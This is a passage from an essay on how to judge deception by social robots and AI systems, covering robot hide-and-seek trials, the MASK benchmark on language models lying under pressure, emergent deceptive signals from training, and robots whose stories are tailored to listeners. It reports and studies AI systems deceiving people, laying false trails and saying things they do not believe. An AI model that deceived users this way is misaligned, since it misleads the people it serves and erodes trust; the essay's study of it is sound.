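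They then had robots play hide-and-seek. In a simulation, the hider could first ask the seeker which sensors it had, since a false heat signal cannot fool a seeker that does not detect heat. The hider escaped 78 percent of the time when it asked no questions and 95 percent when it asked three. This supports their main thesis, that a deceiver does better the more it knows about its target.

The experiment with physical robots used two small wheeled machines with cameras, and coloured markers along the paths to three hiding places. The hider drove to each place ten times and recorded which markers it knocked over on the way, and the seeker did the same separately. In the trials that followed, the hider set off towards one place, knocked over the markers that pointed there, and then turned away to hide somewhere else. The seeker looked at the fallen markers and went to the place they indicated.

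The deception succeeded in 15 of 20 trials, but a seeker choosing at random among three places would miss about 13 times in 20. The pattern of failures is better evidence that the method works. All 5 failures came in the 7 trials in which the hider left the wrong trail, by missing a marker or hitting one by accident. In the 13 trials in which it left the right trail, the seeker went to the wrong place every time, which would happen about once in 200 attempts by random guessing. Wagner and Arkin warn that success in such experiments may only reflect a gullible opponent, and this seeker had learned to trust the markers.

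The hider meets the functional tests for belief and intention well. It uses its real destination to steer, and it chooses a trail for the effect it predicts on the seeker. A judge would not need a second experiment to establish this, because the program contains a table of what the seeker is supposed to think. Few social robots will be this easy to judge, since a language model, for example, contains no such table that anyone could look up.

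### Benefits and ulterior motives

Wagner and Arkin take their definition of deception from Bond and Robinson (1988), who describe it as a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator. The definition does not mention intention, so it covers a grasshopper that looks like moss and rock to a predator, even though the grasshopper has no plan to fool anyone. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of deception by AI systems, also draws on the study of animal signals and defines deception by the false belief it causes and the benefit to the system.

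Biologists can say what benefits a grasshopper, because it either survives to reproduce or does not. It is much less clear what benefits a robot. Kenton and colleagues (2021), who adapted a similar definition to AI, suggest looking at the goal its developers trained it on or the goal implied by its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Tarsney finds the first too narrow and thinks the second has most of the same difficulty as working out a machine's preferences. Sam had no use for the free labour it got from passersby, and if anyone benefited, it was the researchers.

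Defining deception by who benefits also affects whether kind lies count. In *Lies and Deception*, Wagner extends the procedure to speech and separates lies that benefit the liar at the listener's expense from "prosocial" lies, which help the listener and which he does not count as deceptive. On his account, a rescue robot that assures a badly injured man he will be fine, knowing that he probably won't, has lied to him but has not deceived him. The man would surely disagree if he found out. The group's own usage is also inconsistent. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, adopt Bond and Robinson's definition as well, yet they describe misleading a patient with Alzheimer's disease, so that he receives proper treatment, as deception that may be morally necessary. It is clearer to say that the robot deceived the injured man and then ask separately whether it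 should have.

Isaac and Bridewell (2017) separate those questions by defining deception through motive. In *White Lies on Silver Tongues*, they argue that deceptive speech comes from an ulterior motive, a goal that takes priority over standing norms of conversation such as truthfulness. They argue that speech should be judged ethically by this goal, not by whether the words are true. On their account, the rescue robot deceives the injured man because calming him has taken priority over telling him the truth, but its goal may be good. They think social robots will need to be capable of deceptive speech, since much of it is socially useful.

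Their account lets anyone examining a script ask what the robot was trying to achieve without first sorting its true but irrelevant remarks, flattering guesses and outright lies, since all three can serve the same ulterior motive. That motive may also be easier to find in a machine than in a person, if the machine's designers wrote down which goals override which. Wagner objects that Isaac and Bridewell did not build or test their framework in an agent, so it is hard to say how well it would suit a robot.

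On this account, Sam's request for help had no ulterior purpose, because the robot made it openly. But the story varied with the listener because the researchers wanted to see whether this would keep people there longer, and the passerby could not know that. Whether that purpose took priority over a norm of conversation depends on what the norms are when a robot stops a stranger. People expect small talk to suit them, but they may not expect someone to have chosen it to see how much longer they will work.

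### Indifference to truth

A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue in *ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (2024) that language models do not keep track of it at all, because their task is only to produce text that resembles what a person might write. The three writers take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, and they distinguish soft bullshit, which is indifferent to the truth, from hard bullshit, whose speaker also tries to mislead people about what he is doing. They think ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. If they are right, the household robot that misreported the lock did not lie.

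*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is designed to measure whether language models contradict their own beliefs. Earlier tests of honesty mostly measured accuracy, so a model could improve its score by knowing more. MASK compares the same model's answers to two prompts. One is a neutral question about a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The other puts the model under pressure to misstate that fact, for example in a press statement.

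The researchers ask the neutral question three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. Otherwise, they record that the model has no belief. A second language model reads all the answers and identifies what each one commits the first model to. An answer given under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the belief, but evasions and refusals don't count as lies. When people checked 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4 percent of the time.

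Ren and colleagues ran the benchmark, which has about 1,500 examples, on 30 models. Among the ten whose rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 26.6 percent of examples, and Grok 2 most often, on 63 percent. GPT-4o lied on 44.5 percent. No leading model was plainly honest on more than 46 percent, because the models often evaded the question. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so these rates are weak evidence about the models in a robot built today.

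In a set of 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but no more honest. The rank correlation with computing power was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty. The negative correlation may be partly due to the scoring, which cannot count a model as lying if it has no consistent belief, and smaller models were less often consistent. Still, the larger models made false statements under pressure despite their greater accuracy.

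This evidence counts against a simple version of the bullshit claim. If truth played no part in what a language model says, the most capable models would not have given neutral answers that were both consistent and mostly correct (more than 70 percent). These models represent the fact in some way, yet under pressure they often say the opposite. But Frankfurt's bullshitter may also know the fact, such as the poverty rate, and say whatever suits the occasion. If he told the truth when asked plainly and said something else in a press release, he would count as a liar under MASK.

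A judge could test whether the robot is indifferent to the truth or hiding it by changing the fact and seeing what else the robot does differently. Suppose the maker of the household robot has instructed it to reassure its owner at bedtime. If it tells her that the door is locked whatever the lock's sensor reports, and does nothing else differently, it is indifferent to the truth. If it also offers to fetch her book from the hall on nights when the sensor reports an open door, so that she does not see it herself, it is responding to the truth in order to hide it.

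MASK also barely tests for intention. Ren and colleagues adopt Mahon's definition of lying, but they say they built the intent to mislead into the examples and did not check for it in the model. They did ask GPT-4o afterwards whether its answer had been true, in a way meant to take it out of any role it was playing. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6 percent of clear cases. That supports the labels, but a model can reread its earlier answer and correctly label it false even if it did not mean to deceive anyone when it gave it.

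In many of the examples it is also unclear who would be lying. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which uses the benchmark, lists its six kinds of pressure. In one, a person asks the model to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, and in another, a person asks outright for disinformation. That person is not deceived by the result, and the model is closer to a ghostwriter than to a liar. In the kind that matters most for social robots, the operator privately gives the model a fact and encourages it to tell the user something else. A shop could set up a robot this way, and the instructions would then be a record of the operator's intention.

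### The intentions of the people behind the robot

People leave better evidence of what they intended than machines do. A design team writes specifications and messages, and a judge can question its members. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) notes that AI systems are generally thought to lack intentions, but that we can still ask whether their designers or deployers wanted to manipulate anyone. If a swindler has a language model write his fraudulent emails, as in one of Tarsney's examples, the emails are still deceptive even though the model intended nothing.

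Sam's researchers are a less obvious case. They varied the story deliberately, but that doesn't mean they intended anyone to believe something false. Under the earlier test, the question is whether a neutral story would have served them just as well if passersby had believed in a shared background anyway. Even that test doesn't quite fit them, because experimenters want an answer, and finding no difference would also have given them one. A charity that used the same robot on the street to recruit volunteers would want the minutes of people's time.

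The designer and the deployer may also know different things. A workshop in Porto might program its robots to say "I come from Porto", which is true, then move production to Osaka and forget to change the line. A charity in Porto buys one of the new robots, and its manager keeps the line because it brings in more help, although he has read on the label that the robot was made in Osaka. The designers did not mean to mislead anyone, but the manager knows the line is false and uses it for its effect. His intention is the one that counts, because he decided that passersby would hear the line. If he had never seen the label, nobody would have intended to create a false belief, though the workshop would still have been careless.

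A large company can divide knowledge and intent still further. Its marketers may want passersby to think the robot is local without knowing where it was made, while its engineers know where it was made but have never heard the script. No single person both knows the line is false and wants people to believe it. A judge who requires one person to have both the knowledge and the intent will acquit everybody, and a company could arrange its departments to get that result.

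Sometimes training produces a deceptive signal that nobody planned. Wagner and Arkin describe an experiment by Floreano and colleagues (2007), who let robots' signals evolve over many generations. Colonies of genetically similar robots evolved to cooperate. When the robots in a colony were dissimilar and the experimenters bred from the best individuals instead of the best colonies, the robots evolved to signal that they were near food when they were not.

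The same could happen with a robot that talks. Suppose the charity trains a robot built on a language model to maximise minutes of help, and after some weeks the robot starts telling people that it comes from their home town, though no one wrote that claim or asked for it. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* suggests that "emergent" manipulation of this kind, which nobody intends, may be a greater threat than people who use AI to manipulate on purpose.

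The functional test works better here than looking for a guilty person. Training has selected the robot's stories for how many minutes they keep people engaged, so a judge can ask whether the home-town story would keep its advantage if people already held the false belief before hearing it. If it would not, the robot tells that story because it produces the belief, even though nobody at the charity wanted anyone to believe it.

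Once the manager has read the transcripts, leaving the robot running means knowingly letting it give people a false belief. He may still say he does not intend this, because he would be just as happy if people helped for some other reason. This defence can succeed on the traditional definition, since someone can foresee a result without aiming at it. But it persuades few people outside philosophy, and consumer law in many places does not require intent. The robot ethics researchers Sharkey and Sharkey also argue that a robot can deceive people when no one meant it to.

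### Judging by the effect on the listener

Tarsney proposes a test for deception that doesn't depend on anyone's intention. On his definition, a statement is deceptive on some question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions", where she has been given all the available information relevant to the question and enough time to think it over. He argues that a machine able to persuade people to buy a harmful product is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. He also thinks we should hold AI to stricter standards than people, partly because it can address millions of listeners individually.

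The conditions are only semi-ideal because Tarsney does not assume that she reasons well or reaches the right conclusion. He wants a test that researchers could carry out by giving people the information and the time and then asking what they think. He also wants to keep regulators and developers from deciding what people ought to believe. A standard based on the correct belief might allow a machine to hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects so that people reached the justified conclusion that vaccines are generally safe. Tarsney's standard would not excuse this just because the conclusion was right, since it compares what people believe with what they would believe if they had seen the evidence.

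In an invented example, a passerby thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the robot's makers come from her city. After hearing the matched story, she puts the chance at 80 percent. If she would settle on 5 percent with the information and time she needs, the story has moved her away from that figure and is deceptive. If she would settle on 90 percent, the story has moved her closer to it and is not deceptive on this question, even if the person who wrote it thought it was false. If she would settle on 50 percent, the story still counts as deceptive, because it moved her from 20 points below that figure to 30 points above it.

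Tarsney admits that testing even one language model this way, across every subject it might discuss, would take thousands of hours of people's time. Testing a robot with two or three scripts would take far less. Researchers who have already stopped people in a hallway to time them could also ask them what they think about the robot's makers.

Tarsney's test is hard to apply to robots because "available" information means information available to humanity as a whole, such as what anyone can find on the public internet. This suits questions about vaccines or politicians, but no public record shows whether a particular front door is locked, or where a research team bought its robot. A listener who has read everything public might still know nothing about either, and the test would then have nothing to compare her belief with. To use the test on social robots, a judge would have to count the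 sensor's log and the deployer's own files as available too.

The test also depends on how well the listener can reason. A man with dementia might look at all the evidence, take as long as he likes, and still conclude that the robot misses him. If so, a robot that told him it missed him would not move him away from what he would endorse, so on Tarsney's definition it would not be deceiving him. That seems wrong, and the error affects the people who most need protection.

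Thormann objects that definitions based on behaviour, including Tarsney's, do not consistently separate deception from error. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) face a similar problem in *AI Deception* when classifying how AI systems mislead people. They separate strategic deception, in which a system deceives because it has worked out that doing so will promote a goal, from sycophancy and from imitation, in which it repeats common mistakes from its training data. They regard the last two as more complex cases. A robot that repeats a popular myth about its owner's home town and one that invents a story to win her over both move her away from the truth.

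Tarsney can accept much of this, because he is setting a standard for machines, not trying to capture everything people mean by "deceive". He allows that a system's mental states might matter to whether it is to blame. If a broken sensor led the household robot to tell its owner that the door was locked, the statement was deceptive on a version of his test that counts private records, and that is reason enough to repair the robot or take it out of use. Whether anyone deserves blame depends on who knew that the sensor was broken.

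## Judging a misleading appearance or manner

When a resident of a care home comes into the lounge, a robot on the sofa lifts its head, looks at him and makes a small pleased sound. The robot has not stated anything, so it has not lied, but the resident may still believe that it saw him and was glad. It deceived him only if one of those beliefs is false, and Danaher thinks critics of social robots assume too quickly that one is.

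### Why Danaher trusts outward behaviour

Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to machines, holds that a robot's affection is fake because it has no feeling behind it. Danaher replies with a theory he calls ethical behaviourism. He argues that if a robot consistently behaves as though it has a feeling or a capacity, we are justified in believing that it does, at least when we decide how to treat it and what our relationship with it is worth. His theory is about what counts as evidence of feelings. He leaves open what feelings are and does not claim that they are nothing more than behaviour.

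Danaher starts from how people know one another. His partner cannot inspect his love for her, so she has to judge whether his actions fit his words. If behaviour is good enough evidence between people, anyone who rejects it for robots has to name other evidence that outweighs it. He considers two candidates.

One hidden feature that might matter is biology. A critic may say that a dog's whimper expresses pain and a robot's does not, because a dog is made of living tissue. Danaher answers that if the robot's behaviour as a whole were as complete and consistent as the dog's, this objection would rest on a mere preference for biology. Another is a brain. Some people with hydrocephalus lack much of the usual brain tissue yet behave much like everyone else, and nobody dismisses their feelings after seeing a brain scan. Danaher asks us to imagine a person with no brain tissue at all who behaved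 the same way, and he sees no good reason to dismiss her feelings either. Since we are unsure which hidden features matter, he thinks it is safer to extend moral concern too widely than too narrowly.

On this view, a pleased sound is not deceptive merely because a machine makes it. To judge whether the sound is genuine, we have to compare it with the rest of what the robot does. Painted eyes do not show that a robot can see, but it would suggest sight if the robot could also describe your clothes and follow you around the room with its gaze. A robot that shows its owner affection but at other times acts against her interests is inconsistent, and may be a false friend. If it shows some affection but does little else that a friend would do, Danaher considers its behaviour incomplete rather than deceptive.

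A robot's pleased sound is weaker evidence of gladness than a person's smile. We trust one another's smiles partly because other people have bodies and histories like our own. If a designer chose the robot's sound because residents in a trial liked it, we can explain the sound without supposing that the robot is glad.

### Whether behaviour is enough

Musiał (2023), in *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception*, argues that Danaher's test cannot establish when a robot is faking a state it lacks, because behaviour alone does not show which parts of it matter. He imagines a woman whose partner is loving in every way their culture recognises. Even lie detectors and brain scans confirm the love, but the partner does not want to marry, so she concludes that it is a pretence. In one version of the story they marry, the partner becomes less loving, and she is satisfied. In another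 they separate, and the partner treats a new lover in exactly the same way, including refusing to marry, but the new lover never doubts the love. These verdicts depend on how each lover interpreted the behaviour, not on how complete or consistent it was.

Smids (2020) had already argued in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* that the theory works best if we infer whatever best explains a robot's behaviour, and that this requires us to take a position on what is inside the robot. According to Musiał, Danaher later accepted such inferences and agreed that a robot's inner workings matter, but still held that behaviour was sufficient evidence of them. Musiał proposes comparing explanations of behaviour using all the relevant evidence, including the designers' intentions.

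The objection is too strong if it means that Danaher's test never detects a superficial deception. A robot that turns its eyes towards people but cannot tell whether anyone is in the room fails the test. Observers can establish this without the designer's notes, because seeing involves tasks that a robot can get wrong.

No such task settles whether a robot is glad, and Musiał is right about that. Suppose the care-home robot makes its pleased sound for every resident, every day, and never does anything that conflicts with it. A technician then finds that the program plays a recording whenever the camera detects a face. The robot's outward behaviour has not changed, but we now have a better explanation of it. Danaher could count running the program as behaviour, since he has counted observable brain activity that way. But that means looking inside the robot, which his test was supposed to make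 unnecessary.

Musiał admits that his alternative does not decide cases by itself, since it leaves open which evidence is relevant and which explanation is best. But it does give a judge a reason to ask for the program and the design notes before deciding how much weight to give a robot's smile.

### When hiding a capacity is betrayal

Danaher judges a robot much more harshly if it hides something. He calls it undeniably deceptive for a robot to look away while its camera keeps recording. As a rule of thumb, he would allow such concealment only if it serves a greater good, but he wants a stricter rule for companion robots, based on the idea of betrayal.

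He takes his account of betrayal from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who distinguishes thin relations from thick ones. Thin relations, such as a purchase, have a limited purpose and carry few duties. Thick relations, such as family and friendship, rest on a shared history and a sense of belonging, and carry duties of loyalty. Someone betrays another person by giving her good reason to reconsider what their thick relation meant. Usually the betrayer keeps up the signs of closeness while doing something with a third party that undermines it, as in an affair.

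A companion robot could do the same if it laughed with its owner over old photographs and also sent recordings of her to a marketing firm. Danaher argues that companies that sell robots as friends or carers must accept the duties of those roles. The manufacturer also can't claim that the robot was loyal to the company, because the robot built its history with the user. He thinks that some robots, such as one that makes coffee in a shop, may never enter a thick relation. Sam probably didn't enter one either, since the passersby met it only briefly. If Sam deceived them by hiding what it had learned about their backgrounds, it still did not betray them.

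Danaher thinks that, ironically, we can explain the special harm of robot betrayal only if we accept that a robot's friendship can be real. But a swindler who courts a widow for her savings was never her friend, yet she will still feel betrayed, because he encouraged her to trust him and then used that trust. A company that encourages people to trust its robots can wrong them in the same way, whatever the robots feel. Danaher also mentions lawyers and trustees, who owe loyalty without any friendship, though he notes that the law recognises few such relationships.

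### False beliefs that nobody intended

In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) argue that a robot has deceived anyone who falsely believes it cares about them, even if nobody meant it to. Their example is the baby dolls that care homes use to prompt memories and conversation in people with dementia. Manufacturers designed the dolls as children's toys, but many residents come to believe that their doll is a real baby, and they try to feed it or offer it their own bed for the night.

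Tom Sorell and Heather Draper disagree, because they think deception must be intentional. They point out that Paro, a furry robot seal used in therapy, can comfort people even if they don't mistake it for a real seal. Sharkey and Sharkey accept that its makers did not want anyone to make that mistake. But a woman may know Paro is not a real seal and still believe it feels something when she strokes it.

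Danaher would ask how we know that this belief is false. Sharkey and Sharkey assume that present robots feel nothing. If a robot had only a few responses, Danaher might agree that its behaviour was too incomplete to show much feeling, but he would say that the woman had jumped to a conclusion and could correct it by watching the robot more closely. This is poor advice for someone with dementia, who may be unable to make the check or remember its result. If the makers could have foreseen her mistake, they cannot fairly leave her to correct it.

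Sharkey and Sharkey think deception by robots is wrong when it harms people, but they do not object to every illusion. They describe two sorts of harm. People who believe that a robot cares for them may neglect their friends or tell it secrets that it passes on, and their relatives may visit less because the robot seems to be enough company. People who overestimate what a robot understands may put it in charge of things it cannot handle. For example, a robot minding a child might fail to distinguish between the child picking up scissors to cut paper and picking them up to poke into a toaster.

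The evidence for the emotional harms is thin, as Sharkey and Sharkey acknowledge, because no ethics committee would let researchers raise children with only robots for company. They rely partly on studies of children in Romanian orphanages, but those children suffered extreme neglect, so we can learn little from them about the effects of spending an hour a day with a robot seal. In another study they cite, toddlers bonded with a robot over five months at a day-care centre, but this doesn't show that the attachment harmed them. They also cite evidence that robot pets can improve the well-being of vulnerable people.

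They hold developers and sellers partly responsible for harmful false beliefs that they should have foreseen. These include beliefs encouraged by advertising, such as an advertisement that said a toy robot called Cozmo had "real emotions". They would require manufacturers of robots for babies, young children or vulnerable older people to provide evidence first that the robots are safe and beneficial, as drug companies must.

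Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, had made a more sweeping objection to companion robots for old people, which applies even when the robot makes its owner happy. They argued that such robots depend on people mistaking them for something else. This is bad, in their view, because failing to see the world accurately is itself a minor moral failure, and because a person's life does not go better when he wrongly believes that someone loves him. Sparrow (2015), in *Robots in aged care*, again rests the case on objective welfare rather than on how happy people feel.

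The duty to see the world accurately is a weak basis for complaint in a dementia ward, since a man who cannot remember that the robot is a machine has not failed morally. The argument from welfare is better. Suppose two residents are equally content, one because his daughter visits and the other because he thinks a robot misses him. Most of us would rather be the man with the daughter. But this shows only that the robot is worse than a daughter, and for many residents the alternative is an afternoon alone. Sparrow and Sparrow also feared that robots would reduce human contact, which would leave residents alone more often. Like Sharkey and Sharkey's argument, that fear is about effects, and researchers could test it by counting visits before and after a robot arrives.

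### Illusions that the user helps to create

In *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, Coeckelbergh (2017) thinks it is a mistake to start by asking whether a robot's feelings are real. He builds on a comparison with stage magic made by Bruce Tognazzini, a former Apple software designer. Tognazzini observed that a magician does one thing while the audience sees another, and that this is honest as long as the magician does not claim supernatural powers outside the theatre. By the same rule, a robot may act delighted if its makers tell people plainly that it is a machine.

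Coeckelbergh finds this rule attractive and notes that companies often break it by hiding how their robots work. But he objects to dividing the event into a reality that the designer knows and an illusion that the user sees. The user talks to the robot and responds to its movements, so she and the designer create the performance together, with the machine playing a part. Coeckelbergh would therefore ask what kind of performance it is and whether it is good for the people in it. For instance, we might accept a story of friendship with a robot for adults but not for young children. Since users help to create the performance, he gives them some of the responsibility for it, but he gives none to the machine, which cannot answer for what it does.

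As with make-believe, a user can share that responsibility only if she knows she is taking part. This is why Sharkey and Sharkey accept the comparison with magic mainly for audiences who know something about robotics. Coeckelbergh also wants to judge a performance without first settling what the robot can do, which could be dangerous. For example, a resident who tells his robot about chest pain needs to know beforehand whether it can call a nurse.

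Natale (2025), in *Digital media and the banalization of deception*, rejects the assumption that deception happens only when communication goes wrong. He calls deception "banal" when it is so ordinary a part of using media that people no longer notice it. Film viewers, for example, see movement in a series of still pictures. Umbrello and Natale (2024), in *Reframing Deception for Human-Centered AI*, contrast banal deception with "strong" deception and propose that designers of conversational systems use the banal kind for people's benefit while guarding against its risks. A robot that turns its head to show whose turn it is to speak would be an example of banal deception, and a program that passes itself off as human would be an example of strong deception.

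But "banal" describes how familiar an illusion is, and a familiar illusion can still do harm. The staff may have stopped noticing the care-home robot's pleased sound while a resident still takes it for affection. *Reconsidering Deception in Social Robotics* suggests that trying to eliminate deception completely may be pointless, because people become attached to objects anyway. This is a good reason not to ban robots with faces, but it does not excuse a company that deliberately strengthens the attachment to sell something.

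### Grading what a robot claims to be

Babel and colleagues offer designers a four-level scale. They separate what a machine claims, through its design or words, from what people attribute to it. Someone who names her vacuum cleaner is attributing something to a machine that has claimed nothing. The claims build on one another, from being humanlike, to having agency (pursuing its own goals), to having selfhood (a lasting identity with feelings and desires).

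| Level | What the robot claims | Example | Where Babel and colleagues think it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no deception | Nothing humanlike | A delivery robot that does not speak | Machinelike jobs such as cleaning and delivery |
| 1: transparent | Humanlikeness, with reminders that it is a machine | An assistant that says it is just a robot before giving advice | Most applications |
| 2: implicit | Humanlikeness and agency, without correction | An exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" | Only where there is a strong reason, such as health or learning |
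| 3: explicit | Selfhood as well | A robot that tells a suicidal person it will miss her | Rare cases, such as saving a life |

A single sentence can change a robot's level. A vacuum cleaner that said "I love to vacuum!" would move from Level 0 to Level 3, but if it added that it was joking and was only a robot, it would drop to Level 1. Babel and colleagues apply the levels to an experiment in which a small humanoid robot tried to influence people's guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar. In one version the robot cited its computer vision system, which they place around Level 1 or 2. In another it said that it would be happy if people used its guess, which approaches Level 3. The emotional appeal influenced people significantly more, so a designer who wants to persuade people has a motive to choose a higher level.

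The scale has some weak points. Babel and colleagues define deception as deliberate, yet they count humanlike designs that nobody meant to be misleading. They claim to be neutral about whether AI is sentient, but they call a machine's claim to selfhood a lie. Level 1 depends on reminders, and Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that these stop people from becoming attached to a robot. The most serious gap for a judge is that the levels measure only what a robot claims to be, so a plain delivery robot with a hidden microphone would still be at Level 0.

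### A robot with a hidden human operator

In his history of technological illusions, Coeckelbergh mentions the Mechanical Turk, a machine that appeared to play chess before audiences in the eighteenth century. It was a figure in Turkish dress seated at a cabinet. Before a game, its inventor, Wolfgang von Kempelen, opened the cabinet doors to show the clockwork, but a human chess player was hiding inside and chose the moves.

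Robotics researchers use a similar arrangement, which they call Wizard of Oz after the man behind the curtain in the story. An unseen person controls the robot, often so that the researchers can study how people would respond to abilities they have not yet built. In one study that Babel and colleagues classify, a humanoid robot called Pepper ran an experiment. It welcomed participants to "my study" and told them that it would reward them, while a person operated it, largely from a script. Babel and colleagues place this case at Level 2 because of the way the robot talked about itself, and the operator's role does not affect the rating.

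The remedy can add to the deception when a robot has a hidden operator. If the robot says "I am just a robot", it moves down to Level 1, but the sentence strengthens the listener's false belief that no human being is involved. The listener has taken a person's words for a machine's, while most warnings about humanlike machines are meant for people who might make the opposite mistake.

Danaher's behavioural test also gives the wrong answer at first. The operator can make the robot's conversation more complete and consistent than a program might, so an observer would be justified in thinking that the robot understands him. Danaher can reply that he relies on outward behaviour only when nothing suggests that the robot is hiding something. But until someone discovers the operator, the behaviour gives no hint of one. If a robot running a program and a robot controlled by a person held exactly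 the same conversation, a judge could tell them apart only by finding out what produced the words, as Musiał recommends.

Presenting a human-operated robot as autonomous is less obviously hidden state deception, because the operator's mind is not a state of the robot. But the robot can pass everything it hears to a stranger, and presenting it as autonomous conceals that ability.

Danaher asks whose motives a robot's signals really serve. He calls this the Cyrano question, after Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano writes love letters for the handsome Christian and Roxane falls in love with a man who does not exist. Suppose a care-home resident talks every evening to a robot that the night nurse secretly operates from her office. He is wrong to think that the machine understands him, but the nurse does, so Sparrow and Sparrow could not say that he only imagines being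 cared for. If a salesman for the manufacturer operated the robot instead, the same conversation could be a betrayal. Even when the nurse operates it, the resident may be telling the machine things that he would never tell someone he sees in person.

People who never speak to the robot can be misled too. If the manager of the home watches these conversations and concludes that robots can manage the night shift alone, she may cut the staff. Sharkey and Sharkey worry about this kind of overestimation. A demonstration for buyers or investors could cause it even if no one became attached to the robot.

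A judge should also find out how the presenter described the show. Some spectators of the Turk suspected a trick and enjoyed trying to work it out, so Coeckelbergh could fairly say that they took part in the performance. The same isn't true of a laboratory participant who has no idea that anyone is operating the robot, or of customers of a company that presents its robot's conversation as proof of what its software can do.

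## Judging a story altered to suit the listener

Sam's story, unlike the Mechanical Turk's illusion, changed with the listener, and the researchers counted that change as deception in itself. But a doctor can describe an illness in Latin to a colleague and in plain words to the patient without deceiving either of them. Anyone judging a changed story has to find out what changed and what each listener believed afterwards.

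### Six ways of changing a story

Four questions help separate harmless changes from deceptive ones. Is every version true? Does the listener form a false belief? Can she tell that the robot chose its words to suit her? Would she act differently if she heard the version meant for someone else? The table applies them to six invented cases.

| What changes | Example | Is every version true? | Does she form a false belief? | Can she see the tailoring? | Would the other version change what she does? |
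|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording or language | A museum robot gives directions in Portuguese or in Japanese | Yes | No | Yes | No, if she understands both |
| Selection of true facts | A shop robot praises a vacuum cleaner's price to a student and its quiet motor to a parent | Yes | Only if the robot leaves out something that matters, such as a fault | Rarely | Often |
| The robot's own past | A robot says that it comes from Porto, or from Osaka | Not if the two claims conflict | Yes, if she believes a false version or takes a match for luck | Rarely | Possibly |
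| An opinion | A robot tells every customer that it prefers the coat she is holding | Doubtful, since the robot may have no preference | Yes, if she takes it for independent advice | Rarely | Yes, if she relies on the advice |
| A report, after new evidence | A robot tells one flatmate that the door is locked and later tells another that it is open | Yes, each at the time | Only if she misses the correction | There is none | Yes |
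| The level of detail, for a child | A hospital robot warns a parent about bruising and tells the child to expect a pinch | Yes | Not about anything important | The parent can, the child may not | Usually not |

Changing one thing at a time shows what a story depends on. An honest report should stay the same in substance when only the listener changes, and it should change when only the facts do. The robot that reports on the lock passes both tests, even though it tells the two flatmates contradictory things. The robot in the coat shop fails both, because its answer depends on what the customer is holding and would be the same if the coat were badly made.

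The flatmate who heard the first report may still go to bed wrongly believing that the door is locked. The robot did not deceive her when it spoke, since the door was locked then. But if the robot can reach her and corrects only the other flatmate, it leaves her relying on an outdated report. Whoever designed the robot to report on the lock should have planned for this situation.

Changes of wording are usually innocent, but wording can imply a claim. If a robot speaks with the accent of the listener's town, she may conclude that it comes from there, even though it never said so. Tailoring can also go wrong without deceiving anyone. The Conversation's *Why robots can be culturally insensitive* describes a robot from the Caresses project, which developed culturally aware robots to support older people. Perhaps because of his age, the robot asked an elderly British man what had been hardest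 for him and his family in the Second World War. He talked about his father, who was in the Royal Air Force and whom they didn't see for almost four years. The robot told him nothing false, but it asked him a potentially painful question based on a guess about people like him.

A selection of true facts is harder to judge. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a researcher with pharmaceutical funding who truthfully reports that some patients improved and omits that most did not. Listeners can protect themselves by asking what the speaker might be trying to achieve. Fang and colleagues model this vigilance with Bayesian probability, which gives a rule for revising beliefs from evidence.

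An invented case shows how much the method of selection can matter. A shop robot reads a customer one favourable review of a vacuum cleaner. Suppose that three in four reviews of a good machine are favourable, compared with one in four reviews of a bad machine. The customer starts out thinking that the machine is equally likely to be good or bad. If she assumes that the robot picked the review at random, she should put the chance that the machine is good at 75 percent. But suppose the robot looked through four reviews for a favourable one to please her. It would find one for 99.6 percent of good machines and 68.4 percent of bad ones, so she should put the chance at only 59 percent. The review is genuine in both cases, but if she wrongly assumes that the robot picked it at random, she will be 16 percentage points too confident that the machine is good.

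Simplifying a story for a child is honest if the fuller story, when she hears it later, only adds to what she was told. Telling her "You'll feel a pinch" before a needle passes this test. "You won't feel anything" fails because somebody will have to correct it, and the child will probably discover that it's false before they do. Whether saying it would be kind is a separate question.

### The argument that Sam deceived people

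Sanoubari and colleagues don't give Sam's wording in their abstract, so suppose Sam told people from Portugal that it came from Portugal and people from Japan that it came from Japan, and that the two claims couldn't both be true. At most one group of passersby then heard the truth. The scripts would also make it easier to prove what their writer believed, which is usually the hardest part of showing that someone lied. Nobody can believe two stories while knowing they are incompatible, so the writer either knew that one was false or didn't care which was true.

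However, the two claims might both be true. If a workshop in Portugal designed the robot and a factory in Japan assembled it, the robot could reasonably say it came from either country, as a person who grew up in two places might. The researchers would then only have selected the fact that suited each listener.

The complaint about concealment applies even if every word of the story is true. A passerby who hears a robot mention her home country will probably assume that it tells everyone the same thing and that the match is a coincidence, when in fact someone arranged it. Her false belief about why she is hearing the story could affect what she does. A coincidence is a good reason to stop and chat, but she might be more cautious if she knew the mention was meant to keep her there.

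### The reply that nobody believes a robot's life story

One defence of Sam is that nobody thinks a robot has a homeland, so its story was only make-believe. In 2009, Bickmore, Schulman and Yin, who develop computer characters that give health advice, ran an experiment to test whether people would feel deceived by a character that claimed a human past.

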